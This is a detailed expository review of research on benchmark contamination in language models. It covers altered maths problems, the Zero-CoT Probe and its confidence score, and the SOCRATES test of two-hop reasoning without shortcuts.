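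Another approach is to write new problems of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, 1,205 school word problems modelled on GSM8K and written entirely by people. Harder problems would lower scores even without memorisation, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. They also timed 14 people, who solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. When people were asked to pick out the one new problem among five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

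Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions, though the correlation was modest. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k.

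The frontier result may mean that developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or that the models saw it but could solve new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can memorise hundreds of answers and still show no drop.

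Changing the numbers in a problem is easier than writing a new one. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. They took the fall in scores as a sign that models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found the effect in only 8 of them. It also fitted a statistical model with a separate term for large numbers, on the grounds that a different spread of numbers can lower scores by itself. For example, a model given the book problem with 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch might write 15 × 90 = 1,250. It would then be using the right method and making a multiplication error, rather than reciting the original answer of 160.

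*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) most clearly separates the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty. It uses 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set. Annotators changed each problem slightly, usually by altering a number, so that the same method gave a different answer. If the changes only made the problems harder, scores should fall about equally on both sets, but for some models the falls were unequal.

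| Model | Training part, original | Training part, changed | Test part, original | Test part, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B was six times as accurate on problems from the training part as on those from the test part, but this gap disappeared when the numbers were changed. It had probably memorised solutions or answers to many of the training problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, by far the strongest of the four models, showed almost no difference, so changing the numbers gave no evidence that it relied on memory.

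### Changed conditions

Huang and colleagues also made a harder version of each problem, with a small edit that barely changes the wording but makes the original method fail. All 18 models did worse on these versions than on the originals. Scores fell from 94.3% to 78.5% for o1-mini and from 67.0% to 39.4% for GPT-4o. But the new problems require more advanced mathematics by design, so the drop alone is weak evidence of memorisation.

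In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on children's puzzles and altered versions of them. In one puzzle, two cars set out towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver has to say when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. The benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 such pairs of text problems in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the originals and 22.7% on the altered versions, and OpenAI's o1 went from 86.1% to 29.9%. The average drop was 52 points. Longer reasoning did not help on the altered problems, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with it and 26.8% without it.

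The models may have taken the changed phrase for a typing error and answered the question that the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average drop was still 47 points, although o1 rose to 41.0%. The instruction is an imperfect control because 32 of the changed problems have no solution, and a model told that a problem is correct has some reason to assume that a solution exists, for example that the cars do meet.

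People also misread trick questions, so a human baseline matters. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved the familiar versions almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones, often because they reproduced a solution that no longer fitted. These models, like those in RoR-Bench and *MATH-Perturb*, date from 2025 or earlier, so the tests would need to be rerun to show how large the drops are in current systems.

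These drops mostly reveal a memorised method. A model that writes 300 ÷ (60 + 70) ≈ 2.3 hours for cars that are driving apart has applied a familiar procedure without checking whether it fits. It may well have got 2.3 by doing the division it wrote down, rather than adding the division to an answer it already had.

### The original answer to a changed problem

A wrong answer is more informative when it is the correct answer to the original problem. In one of the original problems used by Huang and colleagues, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the changed version, the three present in a specific order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next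 to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which lowers the answer to 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the new conditions correctly. It then concluded that all three people must be sitting consecutively, dropped the requirement about the order, and answered 1/12, which is the answer to the original problem. The text still looks like a derivation from the changed problem. Over 20 runs, the model was right half the time, and 30% of the failures were of this kind.

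Huang and colleagues counted how often a model's answer to one of the harder versions matched the original answer. For 15 of the 18 models, these matches made up less than 10% of all errors. They found only one pair of problems to which a model gave the same response. They also checked 20 failures by hand and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to some form of memorisation, usually because the model had carried over an assumption or technique from the original problem. They conclude that plain recitation of training material was not the main reason for the matching answers.

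Even the 1/12 case is ambiguous. The model may have recalled 1/12 and distorted the conditions to fit it, or it may have misread the conditions and then calculated 10/120 correctly. Changing a number along with the condition would help distinguish the two. With twelve people at the table, the old method gives 12/220, or 3/55, and the correct answer is 1/55. A model that answered 3/55 would have worked through the wrong problem, and one that still answered 1/12 would almost certainly have remembered it.

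## Detecting memorised answers by forbidding the derivation

Altering a question is a poor way to detect memorised answers when the model is good at the subject, because it can work out the new answer. Lan and colleagues' Zero-CoT Probe prevents this by making the model answer immediately, without writing any working. The model answers the original questions first, then new ones with different numbers. If it does clearly better on the originals, it has probably memorised some of their answers.

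### Making the model answer at once

With an open model, the researchers can start the reply themselves with "The final answer is:" and the code that opens a box around a result, so the model's next token has to be part of the answer. Closed models generally don't allow this, so the researchers instruct them to put only the final answer in a box, without any reasoning or explanation.

Models do much worse on multi-step problems when they have to answer without written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Qwen-7B solved 23.1% of GSM8K problems without written reasoning and 91.1% with it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, written reasoning raised the same model's score only from 74.1% to 78.7%. The probe therefore suits multi-step problems, because a correct direct answer is not a sign of memorisation where a model can normally answer without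 written reasoning.

Lan and colleagues score the direct answers in four ways:

- Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly.
- Consistency is the share of questions on which the direct answer matches the one the model gives after a full chain of thought. It can be computed without knowing the correct answers.
- First-token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer.
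- All-token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, each computed with the correct earlier tokens already in place.

For an answer of K tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the last measure is

P_all = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K)

If the model splits 160 into three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the first-token probability is 0.5. The all-token probability is the cube root of their product, 0.36, which is about 0.71. Taking the root stops long answers from scoring lower simply because they have more tokens.

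The two probability measures can detect an answer that the model has only partly memorised. If training raises the probability of 160 from 5% to 30% but the model still gives 150 a higher probability, its accuracy doesn't change, while both probabilities go up.

A model's answers with and without written steps can agree even if it relies entirely on the steps when allowed to write them. For example, it may work out 160 internally when forced to answer at once. Consistency therefore doesn't measure how much the model relies on its reasoning, though Lan and colleagues say it does.

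### New numbers at the same difficulty

A model might answer the original questions directly because it can do the calculations internally. To allow for this, the researchers build a reference set. Each question in it matches an original in structure and difficulty but has different wording, numbers and answer. OpenAI's o3-mini writes the new questions and solutions, with instructions to keep every number at the same order of magnitude as in the original. Two other models check each one, and the researchers keep it only if both judge it correct.

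Five students then rated 100 reference questions for each of GSM8K and MATH. They found 99 of each set correct, and judged 93 of the GSM8K questions and 94 of the MATH questions equal in difficulty to the originals. They judged 5 of the remaining GSM8K questions harder and 2 easier, and 4 of the remaining MATH questions harder and 2 easier.

This suggests that the questions are equally hard with written working, but the probe needs questions that are equally hard to solve mentally. The book problem with 13 inches, 87 pages to the inch and 3 books has the same structure as the original and numbers of the same size, but its answer, 377, is much harder to find mentally than the original's 160. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* acknowledges that even a statistical control for large numbers misses difficulties such as carrying, division by primes and the way a model splits numbers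 into tokens.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) argues that arithmetic is unlikely to explain its largest drops, because models do much worse on its longer problems even though the answers have about as many digits as those of its shorter ones. But both sets of problems were altered, and the models could write out their working, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether new numbers make direct answering harder. A better check is to run the probe on questions the model cannot have seen, where any gap must come from the rewriting or from chance.

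### From a gap to a confidence score

The researchers next test how easily chance could produce the gap. For accuracy and consistency they use McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the model succeeds on one version and fails on the other. Suppose the model gets 30 questions right only in the original version and 14 right only in the reference version. If the versions were equally hard, a split at least this favourable to the originals would occur about 1% of the time (a p-value of about 0.01). For the two probability measures, they estimate the p-value by resampling the questions 10,000 times.

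They then convert the p-value into a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the benchmark is contaminated than if it is clean:

BF = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) if p ≤ 1/e, and BF = 1 otherwise

Here e is about 2.718, so 1/e is about 0.368, and ln is the natural logarithm. The final score, which they call contamination confidence, is

C = BF / (BF + 1)

With p = 0.01, the denominator of the first formula is 2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.125. The Bayes factor is therefore about 8 and the confidence about 0.89.

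That score means that the evidence supports at most an 89% chance of contamination. Lan and colleagues take their formula from *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015). *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* shows that the true Bayes factor cannot exceed the value the formula gives, and warns that a large bound is hard to interpret because the truth may lie well below it. Lan and colleagues therefore describe their score as an upper bound, so it tends to overstate the chance of contamination.

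It also assumes a 50% chance of contamination before the test. If that chance were 10%, the same data would raise it to at most 47%.

The score never falls below 0.5, even if the model does far better on the reference questions, so a score of 0.5 means only that the test found no evidence of contamination. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) makes the general point that calibrations of this kind cannot give positive evidence for the null hypothesis, which here is that the benchmark is clean.

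Lan and colleagues also present the confidence score as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but their own results contradict this. On 50 questions, a model they had deliberately contaminated scored 28.0% on the originals and 18.0% on the reference set, which gave a confidence score of 0.58. On 1,000 questions it scored 26.7% and 16.7%, and the confidence score was 1.00. The gap stayed at ten points while the confidence score rose with the number of questions, so the gap is the better guide to severity.

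### Questions known to be in the training data

The researchers first tried the probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, whose developers report training them on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The researchers took 500 GSM8K questions and 700 MATH questions from those sets and had GPT-4o reword each one without changing its numbers or answer. They thus tested the models on reworded versions of their training questions, whereas a dishonest developer would train a model on reworded questions so that it does well on the originals.

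The table gives the accuracy of direct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1k | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1k | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

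On MATH, Qwen's accuracy was 18 points lower on the reference set than on the original questions. Changing only the wording lowered it by about 6 points, and changing the numbers as well lowered it by another 12. The 12-point drop is better evidence for a link from a question's meaning to its answer, because both sets in that comparison have new wording. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 42.3% on the reworded questions and 33.2% on the reference set. The confidence was close to 1 in most of these comparisons and lowest, at 0.88, for DeepSeek's consistency on reworded GSM8K questions.

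GSM1k, the set of newly written school problems, came out after both models had finished training. Neither model did significantly better on the original GSM1k questions than on renumbered versions, and DeepSeek did slightly worse on the originals. If o3-mini's rewriting made questions noticeably harder to answer directly, a gap should have appeared on GSM1k too.

The GSM1k check is weaker than it looks. The researchers say they sampled 500 questions, but they report a score of exactly 16.5% in every run, which would mean 82.5 correct answers. They most likely used 200 questions, which would make a gap of a few points easy to miss. GSM1k also contains only school arithmetic, so the check cannot rule out that new numbers make MATH problems harder.

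Both models did better on the GSM8K reference questions than on GSM1k, by about 11 points for Qwen and between 3 and 6 for DeepSeek. GSM1k may be harder to answer directly. Alternatively, training on GSM8K may have taught the models the structure of its questions, which helps even when the numbers are new. If so, subtracting the reference score removes that part of the gain from contamination and leaves only the part due to memorised answers.

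### How a written derivation hides the gap

Lan and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on Qwen2.5-Math and let it write a full chain of thought. It scored 95.8% on the original questions, 94.6% on the reworded ones and 96.2% on the reference set. The gap had vanished, and the contamination confidence for accuracy was 0.5. They also varied how much of the reasoning they gave the models, and the gap between contaminated and clean questions widened as they gave less.

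This is the main evidence that written derivations mask memorised answers. When the model writes out its full working, it solves nearly every question, whether or not it has seen the question before, so a memorised answer can barely raise the score.

Masking in this sense concerns scores, and the derivations can still help Qwen reach the right answer. Qwen could not have recalled the answers to the reference questions, yet it got 96.2% of them right when it wrote out its working. On the reworded training questions, it was right 42.3% of the time when answering directly and 94.6% of the time when it wrote out its working. So for at least 52% of those questions, it gave the right answer with a derivation but not without one, although it had trained on the originals. Training on a question evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can answer it without the steps.

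Masking also depends on the model's ability to solve new questions. In the MATH-Perturb study, MetaMath-13B's derivations masked very little because the model could rarely produce a correct one for a new problem.

In an example of masking from *LogitTrace* (2025), a model received only a few keywords from a problem it had answered before and wrote a complete derivation that ended in the right answer. The paper interprets this as direct recall, which someone who saw only the derivation would have no reason to suspect. But this is one selected example, and a model can sometimes rebuild a question from fragments and then solve it, as Qwen2.5 may have done with truncated MATH-500 problems.

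### Models trained on reworded questions

The tests on existing models compare questions from different sources. Lan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, in which they split each of two problem collections in half. They reworded one half in six ways and trained a model on the reworded problems, keeping the other half out of training. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, trained on olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and Qwen3-8B, trained on a mixture of physics, chemistry, business and finance questions. Each model first learned to imitate the worked solutions and then went through reinforcement learning.

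Accuracy rose on the original versions of the questions in the first half and stayed about the same on the second. The probe gave a confidence close to 1 for the first half and between 0.55 and 0.64 for the second, which Qwen2.5-Math had not seen.

Since the two halves came from the same collection, this is the strongest evidence that training on reworded questions can link their meaning to the answer. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained from scratch had shown no such link. The training here targeted these questions and included six versions of each, which is much heavier exposure than a stray forum post would give during pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that the link can form, but not how often it does.

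All four measures were slightly above 0.5 on the unseen half, with p-values of around 0.1. Chance could easily produce these scores, and the measures are not independent of one another. However, all four would also tend to exceed 0.5 if the reference questions were slightly harder to answer directly.

A developer trying to evade detection might also train on questions with new numbers to try to close the gap. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on three reworded and three renumbered versions of each question. Its direct accuracy was 39.2% on the originals and 28.6% on the reference set, so the probe still detected the contamination. If the extra versions had helped the model equally on both sets, the probe would have detected nothing. Lan and colleagues would accept that outcome because they would consider the model to have learned to solve such problems. But a model can get better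 at a benchmark's type of question without getting better at mathematics in general, and the probe would miss that kind of inflated score.

Methods that look for memorised wording fared much worse on reworded questions. One of them, DPCC, checks whether the exact text of a question is more predictable to a model than slightly altered copies. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH, the share of questions it flagged fell from 73.0% to 19.1% after rewording. DPCC calls a benchmark contaminated at 85%, so it would have missed contamination even with the original wording. The researchers also gave Qwen the first 40% of each MATH question and 16 attempts to continue. It reached the right answer at least once for 38.6% of the original questions and 19.1% of the reworded ones.

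*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) independently found that existing detectors are unreliable for models trained to reason at length. Detectors usually have only the questions and answers, while the developer may have trained on reasoning text that nobody else has seen. Even a short period of reinforcement learning hid much of the evidence of contamination. When the researchers contaminated an advanced reasoning model with worked solutions in the last stage of training, most detectors did little better than guessing. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so the detectors could not distinguish those questions from the ones used in training.

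The Zero-CoT Probe detected contamination after reinforcement learning of the same general kind. But Lan and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's long reasoning mode in that experiment, so they have not shown that the probe works on a reasoning model contaminated at the last stage.

### An audit of open and commercial models

Lan and colleagues then applied the probe to models whose exposure to the test questions was unknown, using the GSM8K test set and MATH-500. The table shows the accuracy of direct answers and the resulting confidence.

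| Model | GSM8K original | GSM8K reference | Confidence | MATH-500 original | MATH-500 reference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7% | 28.1% | 0.62 | 34.0% | 32.4% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 | 27.8% | 27.1% | 0.50 | 29.4% | 26.0% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 53.0% | 0.86 | 38.0% | 32.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% | 53.7% | 0.55 | 39.6% | 37.6% | 0.55 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math shows signs of contamination in the probabilities it assigns to correct answers, but almost none in its accuracy. The all-token probability of the correct answer was 0.330 on the original questions and 0.256 on the reference set, for a confidence above 0.998. The model seems to have partly memorised many answers, but rarely well enough to change which answer it gave.

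Wu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct more than half of the MATH-500 questions from 60% of their text. If the version in the audit has memorised the questions about as well, it can reconstruct far more of them than it can answer correctly from memory alone, and it still needs its derivations for most of the benchmark.

For the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Lan and colleagues could use only accuracy and consistency, and those measures would have missed the contamination of Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. GPT-5.1's low scores are therefore weak evidence that it had not memorised the answers, and the researchers say the result is not meant as a claim about its training data. They are less cautious about Qwen3 and take its scores near 0.5 on GSM8K as a strong sign that the test set was not in its training data, but the formula does not justify that conclusion.

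They call GPT-4o contaminated on both benchmarks, with confidence above 0.85. On GSM8K, the accuracy score was 0.855, but the consistency score was only 0.79. The case for MATH-500 is stronger, because both scores were about 0.98 or more.

A closed model might also have reasoned despite the instruction. GPT-4o complied on every GSM8K question, on 94.2% of the MATH-500 originals and on 92.8% of the reference questions. Its direct replies averaged fewer than 20 characters, compared with about 2,000 when it could write freely on MATH-500. GPT-5.1 complied at least 98.6% of the time. No hidden reasoning tokens were reported for either model.

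The few replies that included working don't explain GPT-4o's five-point gap on MATH-500, because GPT-4o wrote out steps slightly more often on the reference questions, which should have narrowed the gap. The researchers expect that instructions to answer directly may work less well on future models, which developers increasingly train to reason step by step. Models can also increasingly answer directly without having memorised the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each answered more than half of the GSM8K reference questions correctly without working, so a correct direct answer from either is poor evidence of memorisation.

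### What the gap means for a single question

Qwen2.5-Math's gap on MATH is 18 points, but this doesn't mean that it had memorised 18% of the answers. It could have worked some of the memorised ones out internally anyway, and those add nothing to the gap. Suppose that memory and the ability to calculate internally are independent, and that the reference questions are exactly as hard as the originals. If m is the share of answers that the model has memorised, its expected accuracy on the originals is

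m + (1 − m) × 0.313 = 0.493

which gives m ≈ 0.26. The memorised share would then be about 26%. If the reference questions are harder, the true figure is lower, and the calculation leaves out answers that the model remembers too faintly to give.

Even for these known training questions, a correct direct answer may not come from memory. Qwen answered 49.3% of the originals correctly without a derivation, and its score on the reference set suggests that it would have answered 31.3% correctly without having memorised them. On the same assumptions, nearly two-thirds of its correct direct answers did not need memory. The probe can therefore show which benchmark a model has partly memorised, but not which questions.

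It also does not show what the model does when allowed to write, because a model that can answer immediately may still take its answer from the steps it writes. The 18-point gap therefore does not estimate how many answers Qwen recalled when it wrote full derivations, and that number could be higher or lower.

The probe could underestimate memorisation because it detects only one kind. A model may have memorised a worked solution as a sequence of text without forming a strong direct link from the question to the answer. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained seem to have done this. If forced to answer immediately, such a model could do equally badly on the original and reference questions. The probe would then detect no memorisation, even though the model's score with full derivations came almost entirely from memory.

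## Two-hop questions answered from a direct link between subject and answer

A model can link a subject directly to an answer without having seen the question. Yang and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking the model to complete a sentence about the year Scarlett Johansson was born, ending "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". People would rarely write such a sentence except as a test, but "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together on many web pages. A model that associates the two names could complete the sentence correctly without knowing when she was born.

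### Three ways to skip the year 1984

In the usual notation, a two-hop question starts from a subject e₁, goes through a bridge entity e₂ and ends at an answer e₃. The relation r₁ leads from the subject to the bridge, and r₂ leads from the bridge to the answer:

r₁(e₁) = e₂ and r₂(e₂) = e₃, so r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃

The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" takes two hops. The first goes from Johansson (e₁) to 1984 (e₂) through her year of birth (r₁), and the second goes from 1984 to the United States (e₃) through the host country of that year's Games (r₂). A direct link from e₁ to e₃ also exists because web pages about Johansson mention the United States, where she was born. This link gives the right answer by luck, and would give the wrong one if another country had hosted the 1984 Games.

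A chat model will often write out that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year, unless it is told not to. It can write these steps whether it used them to reach the answer or relied on a direct link between Johansson and the United States.

An association between subject and answer is one of three shortcuts to "United States". It can work from only part of a name. When a question asks for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, the word "Washington" may be enough to suggest "The Star-Spangled Banner".

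In another shortcut, the model associates the relation with the answer. The words "Summer Olympics" and "country" may make it favour the United States, whoever the question is about. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) reports a similar case, in which a model still gave the answer to a two-hop question after the researchers removed the text of the first hop.

A model may also ignore the mention of the Olympics and name the country that appears most often in its training data. Yang and colleagues count this as a relation-answer shortcut, because the words "the country of" are enough to prompt the guess.

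### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Models could have learned direct links for many of the questions in earlier two-hop tests. Yang and colleagues checked one such test, Compositional Celebrities, against Dolma, a public collection of training text. For 85% of the test's 8,693 questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document. This was true of 100% of questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21% of questions about the country's name in Urdu.

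Their own test, SOCRATES, combines pairs of facts from the public database Wikidata. They chose facts that are well known separately but seldom combined, such as a person's year of birth and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. They left out facts that change over time, such as marriages, which rules out the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They also tried to leave out questions whose subject and answer have another well-known connection, which rules out their Johansson example because she was born in the country that hosted the Games.

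If the bridge is a country, the subject's name can reveal it, so the researchers asked two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone. They dropped the question if either guessed correctly. For example, this check excludes the University of Washington but keeps the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

These steps left about 100,000 questions. The researchers then excluded every question whose subject and answer appeared together in even one document, under any of the names that Wikidata lists for them. They searched six public training collections with about 4.8 billion different documents, and about 32,000 questions remained. Questions with a year as the bridge far outnumbered the rest, so the researchers kept only some of those, which left 7,232 questions in the final test.

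Which questions can be guessed varies by model, so the researchers removed guessable questions during scoring. They gave each model two stripped versions of each question. For the Johansson sentence, one version would replace her name with "the person", and the other would say only "in the year", without mentioning a birth. A question did not count if the model answered both the full question and at least one stripped version correctly.

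In one example, the open model Qwen 2 72B had to name the winner of golf's Masters Tournament in the year the writer Mario Cuenca Sandoval was born. It correctly answered Jack Nicklaus but wrongly gave the year, the bridge between the two facts, as 1966. Cuenca Sandoval was born in 1975, and the model said so when asked only for his birth year. Nicklaus won in both years, and the model also named him when the question left out the writer.

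The researchers also excluded correct answers that came with written reasoning, such as "1984, United States", and answers that listed several candidates. They call the resulting measure latent composability:

latent composability = (two-hop questions answered correctly) / (all two-hop questions)

Both counts include only questions for which the model knows both single facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls a correct answer to a multi-hop question a "shortcut" when the model gets one of the single facts wrong. By that definition, none of the successes in SOCRATES can be a shortcut.

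As the paper describes it, the rule for guessable questions applies only to correct answers. If a model could guess an answer from a stripped version of the question but got the full question wrong, the question still counts as a failure. The rule also discards any correct answer that the model worked out properly but could have guessed. Both effects lower the measured rate.

### Countries and years

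Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families, all dating from 2024 or earlier. The models ranged from open models with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers instructed chat models to fill in the blank and write nothing else. The two best models had the following latent composability.

| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
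| All | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Country as bridge | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year as bridge | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The overall figures mostly reflect the year questions, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a test with mostly country questions would have made the models look far better. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, and 123 of those ask for a national anthem, so the figure of over 80% comes from a narrow range of questions.

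Even the low figures for years may include some lucky guesses. A model with only a rough idea of when someone was born could name a Nobel laureate from about the right decade and occasionally be correct. The stripped questions would not reveal this, because they leave out the person's name.

Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because facts about countries are more often combined in training data. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), gives this some support. In a controlled pretraining experiment, models learned to answer new two-hop questions about people whose facts had appeared in combination during training. They never learned to do so for people whose facts had appeared only separately, even though they knew 97% of the single facts. SOCRATES excludes documents that mention a university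 together with its country's anthem, but not documents that combine the university with other facts about the country.

GPT-4o's composability rose from 7.6% without a written chain of thought to 92.8% with one, and varied much less between countries and years. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work out the birth year internally and use it without writing it down, it scored only 6.1%. When Claude wrote out its reasoning and still failed, it had written the wrong bridge entity in 96% of cases.

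GPT-4o could not answer most of the year questions without writing out its reasoning, and writing down the year probably helped it find the answer. When the bridge was a country, it could usually answer without writing the bridge, so a written derivation may have played no part in producing the answer.

### Where the "factor of three" comes from

*Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that removing direct shortcuts cuts models' performance by nearly a factor of three, and concludes that much of their apparent reasoning ability is illusory. The figure comes from the SOCRATES paper, in which Yang and colleagues compared SOCRATES with a second set of questions that had almost the same mix of relations but no protection against shortcuts. When scoring the second set, they also kept guessable answers and answers that spelled out the bridge. Average latent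 composability on SOCRATES was about a third of the rate on the second set.

The comparison changed both the questions and the scoring, so we can't tell from it how much of the drop came from removing direct links. As an invented example of how the two changes can combine, suppose a model knows both facts for 100 two-hop questions and answers 36 correctly. For 40 of the 100, the subject and answer appear together in some document, and the model gets 24 of those right. Of its other 12 correct answers, 4 are guessable and 2 spell out the bridge.

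| Invented example | Questions | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions with both facts known | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| After removing questions whose subject and answer appear together | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| After also removing guessable answers | 56 | 8 | 14% |
| After also removing answers that spell out the bridge | 54 | 6 | 11% |

Removing the questions with a possible direct link lowers the rate from 36% to 20%, and the scoring rules lower it further, to 11%. The 24 correct answers removed with those questions were not necessarily all shortcuts, since the model may have combined the facts to reach some of them even though a direct link was available.

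Pan and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they attribute the whole drop to direct shortcuts. They also cite the same paper for the claim that models skip the bridge entity entirely when answering shortcut-prone questions, but the paper compared models' activations on country questions and year questions, not on shortcut-prone and protected ones.

### Searching public text when the training data are secret

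The six collections that Yang and colleagues searched can only approximate the data behind GPT-4o or Claude. A commercial model may have trained on books, licensed archives or generated text that none of the six contains. The search also matched only exact names from English Wikidata entries, so it would have missed a page in Khmer that mentions a Cambodian university and gives the anthem's title in Khmer script.

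The search can also be too strict. Two names may appear thousands of words apart in a document, and the model may never have seen them in the same stretch of training text. Excluding such questions does no harm if enough others remain, but here it left very few country questions.

As a check, the researchers searched Google's index of roughly 400 billion documents for the country questions and removed those whose subject and answer appeared together. Latent composability fell by only about 3% on average in relative terms, for instance from 84% to about 81.5%. This makes it less likely that missed documents explain the high scores. But only five models had at least 30 questions left, and Google's index is not the models' training data.

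The open model OLMo 7B allowed a stricter test, because its developers released all its training text in order, along with 557 saved versions of the model from different stages of training. The researchers found 110 questions for which the subject and answer never appeared in the same training sequence, the model had learned both facts at some stage, and its answers never seemed to be guesses. OLMo answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. A question counted as correct if any one saved version answered it correctly, so a few of the 13 may have been lucky. Still, the timing of the correct answers fits latent composition better than a direct link.

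In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that a small Llama 3 model could go from a film to its director's year of birth with no detectable trace of the director. The model tended to answer this way on tasks where one fixed shift in its internal numbers approximately turned subjects into answers. Such a general pattern might work even for a film and a year that never appeared together in training, so the absence of a training document containing both does not prove that the model identified the director first.

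### When an edited fact leaves the answer unchanged

Researchers can also look for direct links by changing the bridge. In knowledge editing, they alter a model's internal settings so that it gives a different answer to a factual question. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, by Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which a model names Japan as the host of the next Olympic Games and Asia as the host continent. The researchers change the host to France, so the continent should become Europe. If the model directly links the next Olympics to Asia, it may name France as the host and still answer Asia.

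Ju and colleagues used three methods to edit facts in GPT-J and LLaMA-2, two open models with 6 and 7 billion parameters. The 3,000 test items were split evenly among two, three and four hops. After each edit, the researchers asked the model for the separate facts and then put the multi-hop question in three wordings. If the model gave all the edited facts correctly but still gave the old final answer, they attributed the failure to a shortcut.

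Depending on the model and method, this happened for at least one wording in 14.6% to 24.1% of items, and for all three wordings in 9.2% to 11.9%. The paper's abstract says shortcuts caused about 20% of the failures, but the percentages in its results are shares of all edited items.

In more than two-thirds of the items, the subject and final answer appeared together in Wikipedia. "Twitter" and "United States of America" did so 35,435 times, while "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never did. Items that kept the old answer in all three wordings had a higher average count, as expected if direct links were responsible. But the counts are so uneven that a few very common pairs could dominate the average.

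The researchers also identified the parts of each model that contributed most to its multi-hop answers and switched them off for items with more than ten shared appearances. In LLaMA-2, this cut the share of old answers from 29–32% to 21–25%. But these parts contributed to the old answer whether the model had used latent composition or a direct link, so switching them off could have weakened both. Correct answers rose by less than 3 percentage points with two of the editing methods and fell slightly with the third.

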